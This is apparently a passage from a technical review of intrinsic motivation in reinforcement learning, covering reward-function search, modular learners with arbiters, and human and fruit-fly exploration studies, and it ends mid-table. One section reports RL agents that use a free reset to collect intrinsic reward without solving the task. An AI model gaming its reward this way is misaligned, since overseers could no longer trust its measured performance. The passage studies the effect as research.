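F is the fitness function, and the average is over many environments. Fitness might count the food an agent eats, but the best reward function may also reward other things. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, developed the framework further. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, applies it to agent design and argues that well-chosen internal rewards can help an agent serve its designer's goals better.

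In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis describe an experiment on a six-by-six grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which assigned different values to being hungry or full and to the boxes being open, half-open or closed.

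In the most informative version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of an agent's life and contained food for the next 10,000. The best reward function gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten and −0.05 at most other times. It reduced the penalty to −0.01 when a box was half-open, which made opening even empty boxes worthwhile. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives playing with the boxes, so they knew what to do when the food appeared.

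Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents played so much that they spent too little time eating, and the search rejected those rewards. The search set the balance between play and eating without a designer choosing the weights.

Just as Agent57 needed a game score, the search needs a measure of fitness, but only while it designs the reward function. After that, the agent can explore with no external score, as these agents did for the first half of their lives. Barto and colleagues say the results support the view that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, since the same search can favour rewards for both eating and play.

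### A search over four drives

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used such a search to look for better needs. The four needs were satisfied, respectively, by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need had three adjustable parameters, for twelve in total: its weight in the total drive, how much one event satisfied it, and how fast it grew back.

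One search method was CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tests a group of candidates and then draws the next group from around the best ones. The other drew candidates at random. Each method tested 120 candidates, and each candidate had three training runs on each of two tasks, for a total of 240 × 6 = 1,440 runs. Metoyer then retested the best three candidates from each method in 120 more runs, bringing the total to 1,560. A candidate's fitness was the agents' average success rate over the whole of training, so candidates that helped agents learn quickly scored higher.

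The winning reward from CMA-ES had positive weights on all four needs. Only the need for new views grew back, so the agent was rewarded once per episode for picking something up, once for dropping it and once for opening or closing something. With each need starting at 0.5, these events could add at most 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10 to the reward, and new views added another 0.14 at the start. None of the four could dominate the reward for long, because three of them stopped contributing after a single event.

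Metoyer tested the winners on the two training tasks and on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 20.

| Reward added to the task | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) | KeyCorridor (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Best from random search | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 20 | 8 | 4 |
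| Three needs chosen by hand | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The CMA-ES reward helped on KeyCorridor, a task that was not used to select it. Agents trained with it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, but their average success rate over training was 0.46, compared with 0.06 for novelty and almost zero for the task reward alone. The three needs from the earlier study did much better, averaging 0.77, but in KeyCorridor they responded only to picking up a key and opening the locked door, so the designer had in effect told the agent what mattered. In UnlockPickup, where they responded to any object or door, they did worse than the CMA-ES reward.

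The unseen task has several doors. Metoyer suggests that agents with the CMA-ES reward may have used up their one reward for opening something by opening the wrong door, but the experiment didn't record which doors they opened. If this is right, switching a drive off after one success stops it from dominating the others but leaves the agent without guidance later.

On the training tasks, the CMA-ES reward was not significantly better than the one from random search. The important choices may have been simple ones, such as rewarding the agent for picking things up and opening doors, but only once. By Metoyer's estimate, about one random candidate in 16 would get these choices right. The small number of runs per candidate also made the search scores unreliable. When retested, the three best CMA-ES candidates all did worse, and the three best random ones all did better.

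### A shortcut the search had never seen

Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and a free reset. Their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with only the task reward had averaged 0.286 in a separate set of runs, so the drives found by the search were again worse than no drives at all once the agent could satisfy them directly.

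Agents with the reset collected an intrinsic reward of 0.637 per episode from their needs, out of a possible 0.640, and agents without it collected 0.592. Someone who checked only this reward could therefore hardly tell an agent that solves the task from one that doesn't.

None of the training environments contained a reset, so the search did not select for rewards that could withstand one. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable shortcuts to the training environments and training on tasks with more varied structures. That would not protect against shortcuts nobody has thought of. The recommendation is also untested, so it is unclear whether a search over these twelve parameters could find a reward that both helps the agent and resists the reset.

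Metoyer wrote both studies, and both used small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly fixed settings. One of those settings controls how strongly PPO favours random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failing agents behaved almost at random. In the studies' favour, Metoyer wrote down the predictions before the runs and reported the ones that failed, including 9 of the 23 hypotheses in the first study. Chance is unlikely to explain the collapse because the differences in success were large, but other researchers would need to repeat the experiments with different algorithms to show how general it is. They could also test other drives, such as a novelty reward for an agent that can erase its memory of where it has been.

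## One learner for each drive

Metoyer's agents learned from a single reward that combined all the drives. A designer can instead give each drive its own learner and combine the drives only when the agent has to act. Each learner receives its drive's reward and estimates the value of every available action. A decision rule, or *arbiter*, then uses all the estimates to choose one action. Agent57 used part of this design, estimating the values of curiosity and the game score separately.

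One advantage of separate learners is that each has less to learn. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any square, so a single learner has to handle 25³ = 15,625 states. A learner that only finds food has to track only the rabbit and the food, which gives 25² = 625 states, and a learner that only avoids the wolf has the same number.

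### Adding the values

The simplest arbiter adds the learners' estimates for each action and picks the action with the largest total:

choose the a that maximises Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is learner i's estimate of the value of action a in state s. Suppose a robot has one learner for curiosity and one for competence. It can explore an unfamiliar hall, practise grasping at its usual bench, or take its toys into the hall and practise there.

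| Action | Curiosity | Competence | Sum | Sum with competence × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the hall | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Practise at the bench | 1 | 4 | 5 | 41 |
| Practise in the hall | 4 | 3 | 7 | 34 |

The robot practises in the hall, although neither learner rates that action highest. If each learner had reported only its highest-rated action, this compromise would not have been among the arbiter's options. But the choice still depends on units. If the competence values are ten times larger, the robot goes to the bench, as the last column shows.

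### One network against four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had one need for each resource. Each need's level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent could see only the squares around it and had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

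One version used a single neural network, trained on a reward that combined all four needs. The other had a smaller network for each need and added the networks' values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single network best, so the choice did not favour the four networks.

The single-network agent did better when it began with random actions and gradually reduced their share over as many as 10,000 steps. The agent with four networks hardly needed this long exploration, and it matched or beat the best single-network agents with only 1% random actions from the start. It also reached stable levels sooner, while the single-network agent overshot its targets first.

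Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need produces exploration that helps the agent learn about the others. When hunger is strongest and the agent heads for food, the water learner also gets experience of places it would not have chosen. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it directly. It implies that an agent with several needs may get some exploration without a curiosity drive.

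Halfway through some runs, the researchers held one need at 20, a level the agent had never experienced. The agent with four networks kept the other three needs near their targets. In the agent with a single network, the other needs moved away from their targets and did not clearly recover.

A follow-up from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. Agents with separate learners again explored without being made to, coped with changing environments, and balanced their needs better as the number of needs grew. According to the paper's analysis, the last two advantages came from the extra exploration and a more efficient representation of the world.

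The 2022 experiment provides little evidence about dominance, because all four needs had the same starting level, target and rate of decline. If one need had been measured in units ten times smaller, its distances from the target would have been ten times larger. With the exponents in this experiment, its rewards would have been a hundred times larger and would probably have dominated the sum.

### The two agents had different rewards

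Both versions used Keramati and Gutkin's need-based reward, the fall in total drive, but they applied the formula differently. With dᵢ for the distance of need i from its target, the drives were

single network: D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

each of the four networks: Dᵢ = √(dᵢ⁴) = dᵢ²

The single network's formula takes one root over all the needs, so a strong need suppresses the others. Each of the four networks avoids this by taking a root over its own need only. The table shows the reward for bringing one need 0.1 closer to its target. Any need not mentioned is 1 away from its target.

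| Need that improves | Single network | That need's own network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 away from its target | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 away, while another is 4 away | 0.011 | 0.19 |
| 1 away, while another is fixed 15 above its target | 0.0008 | 0.19 |

The last row corresponds to the test with the fixed need. Dulberg and colleagues say that need contributes no reward, which is true for its own network. But in the single network's formula, it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the root for the rest of the run, so the reward for looking after the other needs almost disappears. The single network may have failed to recover because of this, not because it was a single network.

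The 2022 paper does not include an obvious control, a single network rewarded for reducing d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄², whose reward would be exactly the sum of the four separate rewards. The result on exploration is probably less affected, because at the start, when all four needs are equally far from their targets, the single network's reward is about half the separate one for every need, so the formula doesn't yet favour any of them.

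### Learners that assume they will be in charge

Dulberg and colleagues trained each network with Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming that the learner's own best action will follow. This assumption is false when there are several learners, because the arbiter may choose a different action. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that adding the values that such learners estimate can lead to worse behaviour for the agent as a whole.

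*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which adding the learners' values leaves the agent stuck. Put in terms of drives, suppose a robot stands between two doors and can use only one. One leads to something new, which gives the curiosity learner a reward of 1, and the other leads to a workbench, which gives the competence learner a reward of 1. The robot can also wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, each learner values waiting at 0.9, because its estimate assumes the robot will take the door that rewards that learner at the next step. The total value is therefore 1.8 for waiting and 1 for each door, so the robot waits forever and gets no reward.

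Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*. The robot is stuck because waiting has a strictly higher score than choosing either door. In the old puzzle of the donkey that starves because it can't decide between food and water, the options are equally good, so a coin toss would save it. The robot's trap remains even when the rewards differ. If the doors are worth 1 and 2, the robot waits whenever the discount factor is above 2/3.

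They found the same behaviour in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man with a separate learner for each possible piece of fruit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With 0.4, it played almost perfectly, but small random errors in the rewards made it do much worse, because distant fruit counted for so little. Dulberg and colleagues' discount factor of 0.5 may have kept their agent from getting stuck in the same way. A competence drive that needs long practice before it produces any reward would need a much higher discount factor.

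Russell and Zimdars's remedy is to train every learner with Sarsa, which updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next. If the robot keeps waiting, each learner finds that waiting leads only to more waiting. When each update replaces the old estimate completely, the value of waiting falls by a tenth each time:

1.8 → 1.62 → 1.46 → 1.31 → 1.18 → 1.06 → 0.96

After six updates it is below 1, and the robot goes through a door. Russell and Zimdars proved that learners trained this way lead to the best policy for the whole agent.

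"Best" here means best for the sum of the rewards. Each learner's estimate satisfies

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

on average, where a′ is the action the arbiter chooses next. Because a′ is the same for all the learners, adding their equations gives

Q(s, a) = (r₁ + r₂ + …) + γ Q(s′, a′)

which is the equation for one learner that receives the summed reward. The agent may learn faster with separate learners, but it ends up with the policy that a plain sum would have produced. Differences in units, fading rewards and steady rewards can all still lead to dominance. The guarantee also requires every learner to see the full state, as Laroche and colleagues point out, so a designer who gives each learner a smaller problem loses it.

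### A direct test of dominance by scale

Simpkins and Isbell tested what happens when one learner's rewards are too large. In their rabbit world, the food learner received a reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step, and the wolf learner received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. They then multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by 10, as might happen if two programmers wrote the learners separately.

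With Sarsa learners and the additive rule, the rabbit's score fell well below its earlier level. The rabbit scored 1 for a step with food, 0 for a step with the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Simpkins and Isbell expected wolf avoidance to replace feeding almost entirely. The lower score fits this, but it combines feeding and avoidance, so it doesn't show how often the rabbit ate.

Their alternative, Arbi-Q, makes the arbiter a learner too. In each state it chooses which learner to follow, and that learner picks the action. The arbiter never compares the learners' values, and multiplying one learner's values by 10 doesn't change the action it ranks highest. The change of scale did not hurt the rabbit's score. The arbiter learned to follow the wolf learner when the wolf was close and the food learner when the wolf was far away.

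But the arbiter needs its own reward, and Simpkins and Isbell used the same score they judged the rabbit by. Agent57 and EIPO also depended on an outside score. The rabbit's designers set the value of a meal relative to a safe step when they chose the numbers 1 and 0.5. It is much less clear what reward an arbiter between curiosity and competence should receive. Arbi-Q also cannot choose a compromise, because every action comes from a single learner. In the earlier table, the robot could explore the hall or practise at the bench, but not practise in the hall.

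Two recent systems also use arbiters, but neither seems to test drives against one another. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) concerns agents that have to keep old skills while learning new ones, and its learners are variants of one algorithm. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) has four controllers, named "stabilize", "avoid", "approach" and "explore". Each proposes a movement and a priority p, and the agent carries out the average of the movements, weighted by

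αⱼ = exp(pⱼ) / (exp(p₁) + … + exp(p₄))

If "avoid" has a priority of 2 and the others have 0, it gets 71% of the weight and the others get about 10% each, so exploration always has some influence. But averaging movements can be dangerous. If one controller would steer left of an obstacle and another would steer right, the average goes straight into it. The agent also has only one value estimate, so "explore" is a way of moving rather than a drive with its own reward.

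### Votes, winners and priorities

An arbiter can also avoid the problem of units by ignoring how strongly each learner prefers an action. In a ranked vote, for example, each learner might give 2 points to its top action, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Changing a learner's units doesn't change its ranking, so it doesn't affect the vote. But in the robot's case, all three actions get 2 points, so the vote is tied. A ranked vote also gives an urgent need the same weight as a slight curiosity.

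Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, that no voting rule can have five desirable properties at once when there are three or more actions. Such a rule would work for any set of learners, pick an action that they all prefer, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore changes of scale and never let one learner always decide. Arbi-Q gives up the last property, in the sense that the arbiter always decides.

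Palm and Schwenker (2019), in *Artificial Development by Reinforcement Learning Can Benefit From Multiple Motivations*, propose keeping a list of values, one for each drive, and giving each drive an urgency that changes over time. Urgency might come from a model of the agent's body or from adding up the rewards a drive has recently received. They would treat curiosity like hunger, with surprise as its reward. They avoid one fixed formula because animals don't seem to have a constant exchange rate between, say, food and drink.

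Palm and Schwenker describe several ways to use the urgencies. The agent can add the weighted values, follow the drive with the largest weighted value (winner-take-all), or require a minimum for some drives and maximise the rest. With equal urgencies, winner-take-all would send the robot to explore the hall, because curiosity's 6 is the largest number in the table. Winner-take-all is as sensitive to units as the sum, and it also ignores compromises. Their paper proposes these rules but does not test them.

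Strict priorities are a version of the minimum. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) lets a lower-ranked task choose only among actions whose value to the higher-ranked task is within a tolerance ε of the best. If competence ranks first and ε is 1, the robot may practise at the bench (competence value 4) or in the hall (3), and curiosity selects the hall. Multiplying the curiosity values by any positive number doesn't change this choice, so curiosity can't take over. Multiplying the competence values by 10 would leave only the bench within the tolerance, so ε has to match the units of the higher-ranked drive.

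Rietz and colleagues showed that their method respects such priorities in simulated robot control, where other methods traded the tasks off against each other. With drives, though, a strict ranking can build in the dominance of the top drive. This works well for a drive to keep the battery charged, because the agent is free to follow its other drives once the battery is charged. But if a competence drive with a small tolerance ranked above curiosity, it might never leave a choice of actions for curiosity to influence.

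### Curiosity against self-maintenance

Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, tested a softer kind of priority on an agent with curiosity and bodily needs. Their rule, C-MORE, keeps a separate value Vₖ for each drive and chooses the action that maximises

−[exp(−(V₁ − c₁)) + exp(−(V₂ − c₂)) + …]

where a higher constant c gives a drive higher priority. The exponentials penalise a neglected drive heavily and give very little credit for extra reward to a drive that already has plenty. Suppose c is 5 for a need and 0 for curiosity:

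| Action | Need | Curiosity | Sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the charger | 6 | 1 | 7 | −0.74 |
| Explore far away | 1 | 9 | 10 | −54.6 |

An agent that adds the values explores, while one that uses C-MORE stays near the charger. Under C-MORE, raising the curiosity value from 9 to 900 would still leave exploring at −54.6, so no amount of novelty can make up for the neglected need.

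Al-Husaini and Rolf compared C-MORE with a weighted sum in a small grid world and a larger one, over ten runs of 100,000 steps. Moving cost energy, some squares restored energy or health, and others did damage. In half of the tests they combined energy and health into one need. They recorded how often the total reward for each need was significantly below zero:

| World | Need | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
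|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Combined | 44% | 1% |
| Small | Energy | 97% | 2% |
| Small | Health | 7% | 1% |
| Large | Combined | 91% | 2% |
| Large | Energy | 97% | 10% |
| Large | Health | 58% | 2% |

Recording each drive separately makes it easy to see when one dominates the others. The weighted-sum agent was driven largely by curiosity and kept exploring while its needs went unmet. The C-MORE agent met its needs and still explored. In the small world, it found the three most rewarding places faster and more consistently than the weighted-sum agent.

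This is the clearest evidence so far that keeping drives separate can prevent dominance, but the comparison favours C-MORE. Al-Husaini and Rolf gave the needs priority constants of 5, but they don't list the weights in the sum or report trying others. A smaller weight on curiosity in the sum might also have protected the needs. The size of the curiosity reward is unclear too. With the published constants, it would always lie between 7.5 and 7.9, but the results include negative totals for curiosity, so the reward must have been calculated differently.

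The designer still has to choose C-MORE's constants, and a constant of 5 means something different if a need's rewards are ten times smaller. Al-Husaini and Rolf tried only a limited range of constants and only a novelty reward. With information gain, which fades as the agent learns, C-MORE might put more and more weight on curiosity when there was nothing left to learn, as a priority based on scarcity does.

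## How people and fruit flies combine motives to explore

For every artificial agent described so far, a designer chose the weights on its drives or a rule for adjusting them. People and animals explore without a designer, so researchers have tried to infer from their behaviour which drives they have and how much weight each one has.

These studies can support three claims. The weakest is that exploration correlates with several measures, such as novelty and empowerment. A stronger claim is that several drives cause the exploration, and a still stronger one is that the balance between those drives shifts with experience. A single drive could produce a correlation with several measures, because someone who wanders widely only to find novelty will also find more things to control.

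### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with trained agents in a slightly simplified version of the survival game Crafter. The analysis covered 26 children aged eight or over and 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did but had no stated goal and saw no score. The researchers also trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps. NovelD rewards an agent for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar territory, APT rewards it for visiting a wide variety of states, and the third, an extrinsic reward, is given for unlocking achievements and staying healthy.

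They then calculated three quantities for every player. A state here means what the player is facing, what they are carrying and any recent rise in their health, food, water or energy.

- *State diversity* is the entropy of the player's visits to different states.
- *Information gain* counts ln(1 + N) for each action the player has tried N times in a state, and averages the increase over all the player's actions.
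- *Empowerment* is the one-step measure, estimated from what the player has seen happen and added up over all states. Untried actions count as having unpredictable results.

Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five of the study's exploration scores. Among both adults and children, state diversity and empowerment correlated positively with the scores based on achievements, while information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues plot these correlations but do not give the coefficients, so their strength is hard to judge.

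Some of the correlation probably comes from the definitions. Making a pickaxe, for example, is an achievement that also creates new states because it changes the player's inventory. Diversity and total empowerment also grow with playing time, and players could quit early. Information gain is an average that falls with repetition. The first try of an action adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the second adds 0.41 and the tenth adds 0.10. A persistent player could therefore end up with high diversity, high empowerment and low information gain whatever their motives were. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the result for information gain may also be weak because a player can score highly on this measure by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

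Because the agents' drives are known, they can be used to check whether drives can be inferred from the measures. APT agents were trained to maximise state diversity but had the lowest diversity of the three trained groups. The agents with the extrinsic reward had about as much diversity and empowerment as the NovelD agents. Inferring these agents' rewards from the measures would have given wrong answers, which is a good reason not to infer people's drives the same way. The study supports the claim about correlation but not the one about causes.

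Setting one's own goals may also motivate exploration, though none of the three measures captures this directly. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often ("I need meat!") unlocked more achievements per episode (correlation 0.8). The sample is tiny and the analysis was exploratory, but self-set goals are central to several of the competence drives.

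### Choosing what to learn

Modelling individual choices can get closer to causes than correlating behaviour with final scores. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people a guessing game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a person saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one feature determined the answer. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, the third required combining two features, and the fourth was random, so nobody could learn it. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, people chose which family to play on each of 250 further turns.

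The model gives each family a value,

U = w₁ × (share correct) + w₂ × (learning progress)

and predicts that people usually choose families with higher values. The share correct covers the last 15 turns with that family. Learning progress is the difference between the shares correct in the first ten and last nine of those turns, ignoring its sign, so getting worse counts as much as getting better. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, defend this way of ignoring the sign, but write that new experiments are needed to tell the competing formulas apart.

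Ten and colleagues compared models using the AIC, a score that falls as predictions improve and rises by 2 for every adjustable number. A model that gives each family a probability of ¼ scores 2 × 250 × ln 4 ≈ 693. The model with both rewards averaged 492 and beat the models with only one reward for more than 70% of people. A score of 492 means the model typically gave a probability of about 0.38 to the family a person chose, which is clearly better than 0.25 but leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained.

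The researchers also randomly assigned people to two groups. One could choose freely, while the other had to learn as much as possible about all four families and expected a test. With each person's weights scaled so that their squares added up to 1, the free group's average weights were 0.255 on success and 0.079 on progress, and the test group's were −0.232 and 0.062. The table applies these weights to three invented cases. The random family gets a progress of 0.14 because its score varies by about that much by chance.

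| Family | Share correct | Progress | Value, free group | Value, test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.246 | −0.217 |
| Improving | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.202 | −0.144 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.139 | −0.107 |

The average free chooser prefers the mastered family, and the average person expecting a test prefers the random one, which nobody can learn. In line with this, the free group spent 33% of its turns on the easiest family, and the test group spent 37% on the random one. Only someone who gave progress much more weight would prefer the improving family. People varied so widely (standard deviations of 0.63 to 0.74) that the averages describe few individuals. Among people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty.

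The instructions reversed the average weight on success and left the weight on progress almost unchanged. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that they caused the change, and that an outside influence can alter one preference without altering the other. It is weaker evidence that progress itself causes people to choose an activity, because although the researchers controlled how hard each family was, people's progress depended partly on their own earlier choices.

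The game also can't separate curiosity from competence. Prediction is the only skill it involves, so learning progress and competence progress are the same number. The model's two terms are closer to two meanings of competence, performance and growth, and the average weight on performance was negative in the test group.

### Several rewards or one curved preference

*Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer, 2021) reanalysed data from 159 people in the free group, using four possible rewards: success, uncertainty (the variance of the feedback), change in success and change in uncertainty. The study fitted a model for each of the 16 combinations, including no reward, to each person's data. The combination that most often ranked first contained success and both kinds of change, and models with three or four rewards generally did better than simpler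 ones.

They also used the fitted models to simulate choices. Models with one reward could reproduce a preference for the easiest family, but not the behaviour of the 30 best learners, who spent more of their time on harder families. Models with three rewards could reproduce that behaviour.

Ten and colleagues analyse how the weights in these models varied but do not list their averages. People differed most in how they weighted uncertainty and changes in uncertainty, and much less in how they weighted success. Combinations of weights correlated only weakly with how much people learned (about 0.16 in absolute value).

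It would be a mistake to count each term as a separate drive, because all four come from the same record of right and wrong guesses. If M is the running share correct, the variance of right-or-wrong feedback is

V = M(1 − M)

A person with a weight of 0.4 on success and 1 on uncertainty values a family with success rate M at 0.4M + M(1 − M), which is highest at M = 0.7. Someone whose only preference was to be right about 70% of the time would make much the same choices.

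The terms for change overlap in a similar way. If a person's share correct rises from 0.85 to 0.95, success changes by 0.10 and uncertainty by 0.08. If it rises from 0.45 to 0.55, success again changes by 0.10, but uncertainty doesn't change, because it equals 0.45 × 0.55 both before and after. The larger models' better fit shows that none of the four quantities is enough by itself, but it doesn't show that people have three or four drives.

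Novelty is a better candidate for a separate drive because it doesn't depend on whether guesses are right. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people move freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. People tended to stay where they were making progress. When they left, their expected progress in an environment and its novelty both influenced where they went next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds also chose activities that were more novel and offered more progress.

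These results support a mix of two curiosity drives, with the caution that novelty depends partly on a person's own past choices. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues left novelty out of their main model because explaining choices by earlier choices would be circular. Success and progress still mattered when they added a term for familiarity.

### Empowerment in Little Alchemy

The clearest human evidence for a mix of curiosity and competence comes from an online game, Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time, which sometimes makes a new one. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players, who tried 158 combinations on average and received no reward beyond the game itself.

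Brändle and colleagues measured the empowerment of an element by counting the other elements it can help to make, not in bits of information. Combining clay with life makes "human", which leads to 83 more elements, while combining space with life makes "alien", which leads to one. Players don't know the results in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate how likely a combination is to work and what it will make. A combination with a 50% chance of making "human" and no other possible result would have a value of 0.5 × 83 = 41.5.

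The competing drive was a form of novelty, which favours elements the player has seldom used. For an element used t times in T turns, its value is

√(ln T / (t + 1))

After 100 turns, this gives 2.15 for an unused element and 0.68 for one the player has used nine times.

Brändle and colleagues compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen. The model that best described the choices included both drives, with weights of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for the novelty term. Players were also more likely to continue after making elements with many uses.

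Both weights should be interpreted with caution. When the researchers tested the method on simulated players, it couldn't fully distinguish those who sought seldom-used elements from those who explored at random, so the second weight may reflect random exploration rather than a drive. Empowerment also overlaps with a simple wish to succeed, because a combination that fails produces nothing. In a stricter test, where the chosen and random combinations either both worked or both failed, empowerment still predicted choices, but with a weight of only 0.08. (This test used the game's true rules instead of the networks' estimates, so this weight is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.) Players also strongly tended to reuse recent elements, partly because the game leaves them on the screen after a failure. Adding this tendency to the model did not reduce the weight on empowerment.

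Brändle and colleagues then ran an experiment to vary what players could know, using two smaller games they had built with the same underlying rules. Tiny Alchemy had meaningful names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels had nonsense names and scrambled pictures. This time they paid people for making new elements.

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average number of turns | 466 | 159 |
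| Weight on empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on seldom-used elements | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Removing the meaning eliminated the effect of empowerment and left the other weight unchanged. This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the game instead of just observing differences between players. It shows that players need knowledge of the world to choose empowering combinations, but not that they want empowerment for its own sake. A player who wanted only to make as many elements as possible would choose in a similar way, and would also be unable to use that knowledge in Tiny Pixels.

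People can guess that "human" will be useful before they have made it, so a drive for control can lead them towards unfamiliar things. The grid-world agents that stayed at home under empowerment lacked the knowledge to make such guesses.

### Twenty drives in a simulated fly

Researchers can't give a person a single drive and see what happens, but they can do this with a simulated animal. In October 2026, some of the researchers who had tested 24 intrinsic rewards in Crafter trained a detailed simulation of a fruit fly with 20 drives, one at a time (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*). Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. The drives included novelty, prediction error, learning progress, state diversity, four versions of empowerment and several rewards for acquiring distinct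 skills.

After 50 million decisions, Kutscher and colleagues stopped the learning and put each agent on a virtual ball, with no light or smell, for nine half-hour runs. The runs matched an earlier experiment that recorded the brains of nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark. The researchers asked whether the agents turned as the flies did, and whether the agents' internal activity predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds in advance.

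Nine of the 20 drives failed at once, because their agents never turned or turned only one way. DIAYN, one of the competence drives, matched the flies best overall. It assigns the agent one of 50 skills and pays

r = ln q + ln 50

where q is the probability that a separate network gives to the correct skill after seeing the agent's state. The reward is zero if the network can only guess (q = 1/50) and 3.9 if it is certain.

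| | Turn direction predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement | Spread of turning bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.90 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 2.27 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 1.46 |

Guessing would give 50%. Turning bias is the logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns, and its spread measures how much individuals differ. For Never Give Up, the spread covers only the six runs with turns in both directions. DIAYN's percentages are higher than the flies', but the ratio between the two percentages is about 1.1 for both DIAYN and the flies. The researchers count this ratio as part of the match because it measures how much internal activity adds to what movement alone reveals.

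No combination of drives outperformed DIAYN, but the study tested very few. Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of novelty, came closest to the flies in how well internal activity predicted turns. None of the 20 methods combined a curiosity drive with a competence drive, so the result shows which single drive makes an agent most like a fly, but not whether flies have only one.

Even that ranking is tentative. Kutscher and colleagues trained each drive only once, so a good drive could have done badly because of an unlucky start. The predictions may also depend heavily on lasting differences between individuals. One fly made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, while another made 27 left and 543 right. Always guessing each fly's favourite direction would score about 61% on the same measure. DIAYN kept one skill throughout each run, so its agents had lasting habits too, and their body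 sensors alone predicted turns with 79% accuracy. The match may therefore reflect persistent habits more than what motivates a fly.

The experiment still helps interpret the human studies. Nine DIAYN runs with the same reward differed from one another about as much as nine flies did, so individuals can explore in very different ways without having different mixtures of drives.

### Does the balance shift with experience?

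In the Crafter study, state diversity rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may guide early exploration and control may matter more later, and that agents might do better if their combination of motives changed in this way. Designers could reasonably try this, but the pattern is weak evidence that people's motives shift, because the trained agents showed the same pattern and each used one reward formula throughout.

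The arithmetic of the two measures may explain much of the pattern. Suppose a player discovers new states at a steady rate, divides their time equally among them and has 1 bit of empowerment in each:

| States discovered | State diversity (bits) | Total empowerment (bits) |
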